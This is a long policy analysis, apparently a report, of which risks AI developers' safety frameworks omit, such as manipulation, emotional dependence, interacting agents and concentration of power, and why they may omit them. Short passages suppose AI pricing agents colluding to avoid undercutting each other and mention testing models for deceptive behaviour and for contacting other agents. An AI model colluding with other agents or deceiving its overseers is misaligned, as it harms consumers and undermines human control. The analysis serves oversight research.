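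The argument about fit is also weaker for AI developers. A search engine and a messaging app are different kinds of service, but most frontier models can answer questions about biology, write code and hold a persuasive conversation. Developers have a better argument about practicability than platforms do, because platforms can count labels and removed advertisements, while there is no agreed test for loss of control.

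The code covers AI only where platforms use it or spread its output. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 42 signatories in February 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop models, but they signed for their platforms and advertising services. Meta has therefore accepted duties on AI-generated content for Facebook and Instagram, but its framework for AI models does not cover manipulation.

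## Which risks are left out, and whether anything else covers them

A company's tests, its product policies or the law may still cover a risk that its safety framework leaves out. To find the risks that nothing covers, we need to start with a list written by someone other than developers, then check what else applies to each risk the framework omits.

### Two broad lists

The longest such list is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them by cause and by type of harm. They divided the types of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which are defined in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors,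 human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves.

On a generous count, the twelve company frameworks together cover eight of the 24 subdomains. Only Cohere covers toxic content, by listing child sexual exploitation, and security flaws, by listing insecure code. Only Meta covers fraud. No company lists any of another eight subdomains, which deal with people's relationships with AI systems or with AI's effects on the economy, society and the environment.

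The repository works well for finding omitted risks but poorly for grading companies, because it puts malware, pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear bombs in one subdomain and divides socioeconomic and environmental harm into six. OpenAI's three tracked categories therefore cover only two of its 24 subdomains, or 8%.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers only eight risks. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they thought rigorous analysis would be especially valuable. They wanted the report to complement other work on broader concerns, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. The absence of privacy and bias from the list therefore doesn't mean that they consider either unimportant.

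### Risks against instruments

The matrix below lists the risks that frameworks most often omit and shows whether the two broad lists, the frameworks, the EU code of practice and California's SB 53 cover them. The framework counts come from METR's December 2025 comparison, updated to include the 2026 revisions. "Example" means that signatories of the EU code must consider the risk but may conclude that it is not systemic.

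| Risk | MIT subdomain | 2026 Safety Report | Company frameworks | EU code | SB 53 | Tests outside the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Influence at scale; fraud | Yes | 4 of 12 | Must assess | – | Anthropic, xAI |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks and weapons | – | 5 of 12 | Must assess | Yes | – |
| Discrimination | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance | – | 2 of 12 | Example | – | Anthropic |
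| Privacy | Compromise of privacy | – | None | Example | – | – |
| Emotional dependence and mental health | Overreliance and unsafe use | Partly, under autonomy | None | Example | – | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Child sexual exploitation | Toxic content | Partly, under criminal content | 1 of 12 | Example | – | Anthropic |
| Interacting AI agents | Multi-agent risks | – | None | Left to the company's search | – | OpenAI, in part |
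| Concentration of power | Power centralization | – | None | Example | – | – |
| Job loss | Inequality and employment quality | Yes | None | Partly, under economic security | – | – |
| Environmental harm | Environmental harm | – | None | Example | – | – |
| Risks not yet identified | – | – | Microsoft names search methods | Search required | – | – |

The last column covers only tests in the company documents discussed below, so some developers may test for a risk even if it has a dash there. ISO/IEC 42001 has no column because it does not require a company to assess any of these risks by name.

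The last row is hard for any list to cover. Slattery and colleagues compiled their repository from existing frameworks, so it can contain only risks that someone had already thought of. It began with 23 subdomains and later gained a 24th, on interacting agents. The EU code's compulsory search is the only duty in the matrix that could find a risk before it appears on anyone's list.

### Mental health: many tests and no threshold

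Emotional dependence is the best example of how much a company can do about a risk outside its framework. The MIT definition covers people who trust or rely on an AI system too much, including those who become attached to it and withdraw from others. None of the twelve frameworks lists this risk, but OpenAI has built a sizeable set of tests for it in about a year.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards.) In August 2026, OpenAI added its first dedicated tests for users under 18, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. A month later, it released an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies, but the new one also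 includes everyday conversations about stress or a difficult relationship.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes such tests. OpenAI takes difficult conversations modelled on real use and measures how often the model avoids a response that OpenAI's policies forbid. In the tests on self-harm and violence, the model usually has to recognise the danger from the conversation as a whole, because no single message reveals it. The tests for teenagers cover six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

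But a comparison with the previous model does not show whether the new one is safe enough to release. Astra's "critical" rating for cyber offence requires safeguards, but OpenAI has not promised any specific action at any level of emotional reliance.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that the models had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that there was room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It said it had largely dealt with these problems on its own site, claude.ai, by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), and that it was working on them in training for future models. The system prompt change would not by itself protect people who talk to the same models through another company's app.

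*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for reporting the decline quietly under a reassuring headline. It also finds that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. The criticism of the presentation seems fair, although outsiders know about the decline only because Anthropic measured and published it. The larger problem is that a worse result had no agreed consequence. A threshold would have required Anthropic to show that the models had not crossed it.

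Harm to mental health may also be large enough to belong in a framework. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If a flaw in a model contributed to the death of one user in 500,000, that would be 2,000 deaths. That rate is invented, and it would be very hard to show that the model had caused any particular death, but a small individual risk can reach OpenAI's threshold because so many people use the product.

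### Other omissions with some cover

Child sexual exploitation is the risk best covered outside the frameworks. Criminal law in most countries already prohibits child sexual abuse material, and the EU now bans AI systems that generate it. Anthropic also tests for this risk, and one of its mid-2026 system cards has a section on child safety. Adding it to a framework would probably help less than adding any other risk in the matrix, though a legal ban does not make a model behave well, as the June results showed.

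Discrimination is less well covered. Anthropic's card includes a standard benchmark that tests for social stereotypes in a model's answers to questions. This can reveal biased answers, but not the effects of thousands of employers using the model to sort applications. Employment discrimination laws apply to those employers, but they work poorly against thinly spread bias like that in the earlier example of recruitment tools.

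The argument that other rules already deal with the risk is convincing for privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bills and policies, against the repository's subdomains. Privacy was one of the five subdomains covered by the most documents. The EU's data protection law also applies to AI companies whether or not their frameworks mention it.

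Manipulation is covered more than the four frameworks suggest. The same Anthropic card includes tests on election integrity and on whether a model acting as an agent will run a malicious influence campaign. In July 2026 Anthropic added election tests that run over several exchanges, and found fewer failed and borderline responses from Claude Opus 5 than from its predecessor. These tests mainly check whether a model behaves acceptably when someone asks it for help. A capability threshold would also need a measure of how far the model could change people's minds if its safeguards failed, which these tests do not provide.

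SB 53 and the EU code both cover nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI's compliance framework lists them without setting tiers for them.

### Tested but not listed, listed but barely tested

The risks that companies test for often differ from those listed in their frameworks, so the frameworks alone don't determine what companies test. The Future of Life Institute compared the dangerous-capability tests that developers reported for their leading models of 2025. Its findings show that developers tested for some risks that their frameworks at the time left out, and reported no tests for some risks that their frameworks included.

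| Model | Risk | Place in the framework | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Cyber offence | Under study, no threshold | Public benchmarks, 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Persuasion | Not listed | MakeMeSay, a persuasion test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Chemical weapons | Threshold | None |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Chemical weapons | Threshold, shared with biological weapons | All the named tests concern biology |
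| Llama 4 (Meta) | Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Tests mentioned, without scope or methods |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Within CBRN | Experts' judgement of open-ended answers |

Anthropic did not test for chemical weapons, even though it had a threshold for them, but tested thoroughly for cyber offence despite having no threshold for it. xAI tested Grok 4 for persuasion, a risk its framework did not then name. It used OpenAI's MakeMeSay test, in which a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a code word without realising it. This tests persuasion, but on a task far removed from influencing an election. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework four months before xAI published the Grok 4 results.

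A test can also measure something other than the risk the framework is meant to address. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This measures whether the model refuses, so a model that knows a great deal about nerve agents could still pass.

The mismatches persisted in late 2026. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, based on a range of tests, although its scaling policy no longer lists cyber risk. OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has a category called "Biological and Chemical Capabilities", but the headings for the tests that inform the category's two thresholds mention only biological capabilities. The card's additional assessments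 may include chemistry questions, and biology arguably deserves priority because a pathogen can spread. Even so, readers would expect a chemical threshold to come with a test that could show a model crossing it.

The Institute found no dangerous-capability tests for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and none of the three companies had published a framework or listed risks. A longer reference list would change nothing at these companies until they start testing.

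So a framework doesn't reliably show which risks its developer examines. Listing a risk mainly adds a promise to keep testing for it and to act on a bad result.

### The case for narrow lists

Defenders of short lists argue, with good reason, that time, money and specialists are limited, so developers have to choose which risks to work on, as risk managers in every field do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that organisations must triage risks for this reason. Anthropic argues similarly for concentrating on a few threats. A framework that lists 24 risks but has a serious test for only three might look better than it is, and the people who run it could spend their time filling in the other 21 entries.

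This is an argument for choosing the gravest risks, but companies' lists probably include some lesser risks and omit some of the gravest. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see those of their peers and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

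| Risk | No additional measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Concentration of power, which no framework lists, comes close in severity to cyberattacks and weapons, which nearly all of them list. The confidence intervals, 12.1 to 24.8% and 15.1 to 27.5%, overlap heavily. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% picked concentration of power and 26.8% picked cyberattacks and weapons. It would be hard to justify including cyberattacks and weapons but omitting concentration of power on severity alone.

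The absolute numbers deserve some scepticism. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against this inference, because catastrophes may be correlated and the experts were not asked for a joint probability. But the result suggests that the panel was pessimistic or the definition of catastrophe was loose. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, and a moderate rise in unemployment could cause it. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, though it too compares very different kinds of harm.

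A defender of narrow lists could answer that severity alone does not justify including a risk, because a developer should concentrate on what it can prevent. In their second set of estimates, the experts estimated that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would reduce the probability for cyberattacks and weapons by nine percentage points (a cut of about 43%) and for concentration of power by seven (about 39%). The panel evidently thought that the risk from concentration of power could be reduced. But these measures include government action, and the survey does not separate what a developer could achieve alone.

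The argument from limited testing capacity is weaker than it once was. OpenAI and Anthropic already test one model after another for mental health, child safety and bias, so limited capacity can't explain why these risks have no thresholds. The argument is stronger where a useful test needs months of laboratory work, or where the harm emerges only from the behaviour of many people and companies. In any case, listing a risk with a reason for not testing it takes very little work, as the statement of applicability under ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

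When the drafters of the EU code shortened their compulsory list, they argued that existing law already covered some risks. That argument works for privacy and child sexual abuse material, and partly for discrimination, but it works badly for risks that legislators have also neglected. In the AGORA ratings, the five subdomains with the fewest documents were AI welfare, interacting agents, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. None of the twelve frameworks lists any of them. Developers and legislators seem to have overlooked much the same risks, so neither can safely assume that the other is dealing with them.

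The experts in the Delphi study assigned high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to developers of general-purpose AI, and also to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. It adds that guardrails on models may not solve problems such as market concentration, which may also call for competition policy and labour protections. This partly justifies the narrow lists, because a developer can refuse to release a model that helps to build a weapon, but a capability threshold will not stop the company itself from becoming too powerful.

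### Risks that almost nothing covers

Interacting AI agents are the clearest case. The repository's definition includes agents that collude or come into conflict, and failures that cascade from one system to the next. For example, several retailers could let agents set their prices, and the agents could learn that every retailer earns more if none undercuts the others. Each agent might pass all of its developer's tests, because the harm arises only when the agents interact.

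OpenAI has begun to test a small part of this. Its Astra card includes a section on unintended communication between agents, with tests of whether a model searches for other agents' messages and whether it engages with them. These tests are useful, but they cover only one company's model. They do not show how agents from many developers would behave together in a market, and no single developer could easily find out.

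Concentration of power is almost as neglected. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 laws, frameworks and declarations from 0 to 3 on 29 risks, with an average of 0.64. On economic and systemic risks, including market concentration and job losses, Anthropic's scaling policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework 0.0, although both scored 2.3 on alignment and control. These scores are one analyst's judgments of what the documents require, and they can understate what developers do in practice. For instance, monitoring for deceptive alignment scored near zero, yet the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both test for deceptive behaviour. Developers don't seem to have comparable tests for concentration of power.

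Job loss is one of the eight risks in the *International AI Safety Report*, and governments already have unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and labour law that apply whatever the cause. But no one has a duty to estimate a model's effect on employment before its release. The forum analysis proposes that companies report AI-driven changes in their workforce above a certain size, much as banks report large exposures. Anthropic's threshold for automated research already depends on whether a model could replace the company's own scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and developers could make the same assessment for other jobs, such as accounting. The result would be only a rough guide to unemployment, which also depends on demand, wages and policy.

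Environmental harm is only partly covered, because general environmental and planning law applies to data centres but no framework treats a model's energy use as a risk to assess. The welfare of AI systems is harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about it but left the ratings out of their main charts, because some experts had judged harm to AI systems and others harm to humans.

Reading the frameworks confirms that they omit interacting agents and concentration of power, but the evidence about law is weaker. An earlier pilot study, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before using one of the models to rate more than 950. It also found interacting agents among the three least covered subdomains. The model tends to overrate coverage where there is little, so the true coverage of neglected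 risks may be lower than the ratings imply. But AGORA consists mostly of American documents, many of them proposals, and all of them are about AI. It therefore misses general competition law, which can apply to an AI company that dominates its market, and to retailers whose agents fix prices, without mentioning AI.

It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that no published company framework covers either risk, and that AI-specific rules in the United States rarely do. Other laws may still apply, and a signatory of the EU code may even have assessed one of the risks in a confidential Model Report.

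## Why the same risks are left out

Most company frameworks leave out manipulation, and none covers interacting AI agents or the concentration of power. Developers rarely explain these omissions, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what developers do. There are six plausible ones:

- The risk is hard to measure, so the developer cannot write a meaningful threshold.
- Safeguards against it would be expensive or would delay releases.
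- Limiting it would interfere with the product. A company that sells a sales assistant may not want a ceiling on how persuasive it can be.
- A written commitment creates legal exposure if the company later breaks it.
- Other developers leave the risk out, so nobody expects to see it.
- The developer sincerely believes that the risk is small.

Only the last reason concerns how dangerous the risk is, so a developer could consider a risk serious and still leave it out for any of the other five.

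### A simple model of what developers list

Suppose that a developer lists a risk domain if

V + 3s > C

where V is the benefit of listing the domain, C is the cost, and s is the share of the developer's peers that list it, from 0 to 1. The benefit might be better protection, or the trust of customers and regulators. Difficult measurement, expensive safeguards, conflict with the product and legal exposure all raise C, while a sincere judgement that the risk is small lowers V. The number 3 sets the strength of imitation: if every peer lists a domain, their example is worth three points on the same scale as V and C.

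The table uses invented values. Its last column is (C − V) ÷ 3, the share of peers at which benefits and costs balance.

| Domain | V | C | Does a developer list it if no peer does? | Share of peers that must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 6 | 3 | Yes | – |
| Cyber offence | 6 | 4 | Yes | – |
| Automated AI research | 4 | 4.5 | No | 1/6 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 5 | No | 2/3 |

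A developer compares 3 with 5 and leaves manipulation out if no peer lists it, but compares 6 with 5 and includes it if every peer does. Both situations are stable, although the risk, the science and the costs are the same in each. Developers could therefore omit a risk for years simply because the first few frameworks happened to leave it out.

A rule that requires most companies to cover a risk could lead the rest to cover it too. Four of the twelve companies with frameworks list manipulation voluntarily. Meta is not one of them, so four of its 11 peers list it and its total is 3 + 3 × 4/11, or about 4.1, which is below the 5 at which it would add manipulation. But seven of the twelve have signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires them to assess manipulation. If all seven listed it publicly and NVIDIA kept its existing entry, eight of Meta's peers would list it and Meta's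 total would be about 5.2. Meta, G42, Magic and Naver would then all add manipulation, although none of them has signed the code. If only seven peers listed it, the total would be about 4.9 and none of the four would add it.

Imitation can also lead companies to remove risks from their lists. If all twelve companies listed manipulation and four then dropped it, each of the other eight would have only seven peers still listing it, and would drop it too. TikTok similarly made its fact-checking measures under the EU disinformation code conditional on comparable services doing the same.

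The model is too simple in at least two ways. First, it assumes that every company has the same benefits and costs, but these evidently differ. With these values, all twelve companies should already list automated AI research because six do, yet the other six don't. A developer whose models are far from automating research gains little from a threshold for it. Second, the model ignores how the cost of an entry depends on what it requires. If a threshold for manipulation has a cost of 5 but a promise to research it has a cost of only 2, a developer will name the risk without waiting for its peers and still set no threshold, which is roughly what Microsoft did in its 2026 framework. Because anyone can choose values of V and C to fit the lists, the model illustrates how imitation could work but cannot prove that it happens.

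### Why silence rarely counts against a developer

The benefit of listing a risk depends partly on whether anyone notices when a company leaves it out. Economists have a well-known argument that people should notice. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie. A sensible buyer assumes that any fact he withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

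If five developers run serious tests for one, two, three, four and five risks respectively, and none publishes its list, customers assume each tests for the average, three. The developer that tests for five gains by publishing its list, which lowers the average among the silent ones to 2.5. The developer that tests for four then gains by publishing, followed by the one that tests for three and the one that tests for two. Only the last developer stays silent, and customers can infer that it tests for just one risk. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that if this process worked, governments would not need to make disclosure compulsory.

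It often fails because it rests on strong assumptions, the most important here being that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Amazon's framework names three domains but gives no sign that manipulation is missing, so a reader has to compare it with a longer list to notice the gap. Graders such as Stelling and colleagues do this when they mark a company down for a missing domain. A customer who has never seen such a list has no reason to be suspicious.

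Readers also have to be able to check what they are told. Milgrom's salesman cannot lie, because the buyer can check his claims or the law forbids it. Hardly any customer can check whether a developer has properly tested whether its model would help with nerve agents. A careful developer therefore gets little more credit than a careless one for listing the risk, so it has less reason to list it.

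Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the unreported facts are no more favourable than the least favourable one reported. By the same logic, a company with a short framework could choose to cover the risks it handles best.

In practice, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety frameworks get very little such feedback, since it may take years to learn whether a missing risk mattered.

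Even a developer with good results may prefer not to publish them. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Even those whose cigarettes were less harmful were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, because the news would have hurt demand for every brand. A developer that published a low manipulation score might similarly remind people that chatbots in general can manipulate them. Sellers with good results today may also worry about having to publish worse ones later, which seems especially relevant to AI because each model is usually more capable than the last. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that firms may withhold information even when disclosure is free, if products differ in several ways and customers want different things. Frontier models differ in price, ability and style as well as safety.

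Requiring developers to give a reason for each risk they leave out, as companies do for controls under ISO/IEC 42001, could change this calculation by making omissions visible. In the model, the benefit of listing manipulation might rise from 3 to 5.5, and developers would then list it without waiting for anyone else. But a duty to publish can backfire. Dranove and Jin describe how a drug company that had to disclose every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them. They also cite theoretical work in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality neglect the others. A duty to publish test results would therefore work best alongside a duty to test, and a short compulsory list could draw effort away from the risks not on it.

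### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Evidence from the chemical industry suggests what can happen after companies join a voluntary programme that lets them set their own targets. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created such a programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

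Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required actions but did not set targets for results. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste and releases, but could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

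*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and classed it as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

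Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

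The study weakens the assumption that companies that sign pose little risk, because those that need protection have a strong reason to sign. King and Lenox also describe how a shared programme can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice. A standard list of AI risks might protect developers in the same way, which would give them a reason to copy it whatever they thought of its omissions.

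The comparison is limited because Responsible Care had many more members than the Seoul commitments, and because King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less, not which hazards they chose to address. They could test this because the government kept an inventory of emissions independent of the programme. There is no comparable record of how much danger each AI model poses, so nobody could run the same test on safety frameworks.

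King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body with a better reputation for controlling its members. It had fewer members, they competed less, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The AI Office could back the EU code in a similar way, but no regulator backs the Seoul commitments.

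Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts individual firms to leave the effort to others. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties.

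In its reply to the research, the chemical industry said it had replaced its old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Verification addresses firms that break their promises, but it does less about firms that promised the wrong things, as ISO/IEC 42001 shows.

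### The Frontier Model Forum's consensus

The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body of AI developers, has described which risks belong in a framework. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (18 June 2025) surveys the frameworks of the Forum's six members at the time. Each covered at least two of the Forum's three consensus domains (CBRN weapons, cyber threats and autonomous behaviour).

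The Forum makes a reasonable case for this short list. It reserves frameworks for harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and compares this with the British government's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. It adds that countries generally agree about the risks in the frameworks, some of which international law already covers, whereas views of other AI risks may depend on culture. This is a fair point about manipulation, because countries may disagree about whether a campaign is propaganda or public information. But countries can agree about a risk for reasons other than how dangerous it is. They agree easily about nerve agents partly because no legitimate business depends on them.

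The taxonomy is also somewhat circular. The Forum looked at the risks its members had included, described what those risks had in common, and suggested judging new risks by the same features. A developer that follows this advice will probably arrive at much the same list, either because the list is right or because the criteria came from it.

The consensus soon changed. When the Forum published the taxonomy, none of its six members' frameworks covered manipulation, since OpenAI had removed persuasion two months earlier. By July 2026, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had added manipulation to their voluntary frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had named it in their compliance frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers also added sections on misalignment and autonomous replication during 2025. The Forum had said that consensus might extend to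 more domains. But the EU published its code three weeks after the taxonomy, and the code was probably a bigger reason than any new finding for four of the six members to include manipulation.

Companies also affect one another because some judge a model by the danger it adds to what is already available. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is on the market. But if each release raises the baseline for the next, the total risk can grow without any company crossing its own limit. The Forum calls this "risk creep".

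### Testing the explanations

Each of the six explanations fits some of the cases, and none fits all of them.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult measurement | METR's template has no tier for manipulation | Seven of the twelve companies list loss of control, which also lacks an agreed test |
| Expensive safeguards | xAI dropped cyber thresholds that its own model exceeded | OpenAI kept its cyber threshold although it meant slowing the development of Astra |
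| Conflict with the product | No framework lists emotional dependence | Six companies list automated AI research, which is also a business goal |
| Legal exposure | Platforms dropped measures before audits began | OpenAI dropped persuasion before any AI law made frameworks binding |
| Imitation | OpenAI's five tests for inclusion closely follow Meta's four | OpenAI dropped manipulation in the year that Google DeepMind added it |
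| Sincere judgement | Nuclear weapons, for which materials are the main obstacle | Concentration of power, which experts rate almost as highly as cyberattacks and weapons |

The difficulty of measuring a risk better explains why developers say little about it than why they leave it out. A developer can list a risk and admit that it has no test for it, as OpenAI does with its research categories. METR's blank tier suggests that a threshold for manipulation is hard to write, but that doesn't justify leaving manipulation off the list.

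The burden of safeguards seems to affect the thresholds companies set more than the risks they list. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, but xAI still kept cyber weapons on its list of risks. xAI may have removed the thresholds because it decided that the tests were a poor guide to real danger, although the timing is also consistent with wanting to avoid the consequences of exceeding them.

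Developers may leave out risks when addressing them would conflict with their products, and this explanation fits the broad pattern well. A developer loses few customers by refusing to help with pathogens, while many customers want persuasive writing or a companion they enjoy talking to. The main exception is automated AI research, which half of developers list as a risk even though developers badly want it. Commercial interest may still explain why some thresholds for it are high, such as Amazon's.

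Most of the omissions are older than the laws, so legal exposure cannot explain them. It could explain vague wording. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but they regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. So far, new laws have mostly led AI developers to add risks to their lists, as Microsoft and xAI did. The platforms could reduce their commitments more easily because the disinformation code let them drop individual measures.

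Imitation would explain why so many lists of risks look alike, but developers copy selectively. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. On governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. These gaps would be much smaller if companies copied good practice from each other. Copying a list of three domains is easy, but commissioning an independent audit or hiring a risk officer costs money and limits what managers can do.

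### Self-interest and sound priorities

A developer may leave a risk out of its framework because covering it would be inconvenient, or because it is honestly concentrating on the worst risks. Either reason may lead to the same framework, and much of the evidence is consistent with both.

OpenAI's two frameworks include manipulation as a risk only where the law requires it. A company protecting its product would do this, but so would one that sincerely considered manipulation a lesser risk. Comparing the frameworks shows that it matters who draws up the list, but it cannot establish OpenAI's motive.

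Twelve companies could have left out the same risks because they share a commercial interest or because they read the same research. The lack of an explanation does not reveal the motive either, since a company might be hiding a bad reason or might never have thought it needed to write down a good one.

Lists written by people with no commercial stake in AI are more informative. METR leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its template, so self-interest isn't needed to explain why OpenAI and Meta set no threshold for them. But the EU code requires developers to address manipulation, and the experts in the Delphi study were very worried about the concentration of power, so sound priorities are a weaker explanation for why developers omit those two risks. The comparison is imperfect because the code's drafters and the experts were thinking about society as a whole, while a developer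 may reasonably ask what it can prevent by changing or withholding its own model.

Developers could help explain why they leave out some risks by rating every risk they considered and publishing the ratings with the final list. Readers could then see whether a company had left out a risk it rated as grave. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. Cohere came closest, rating different kinds of harm from low to very high.
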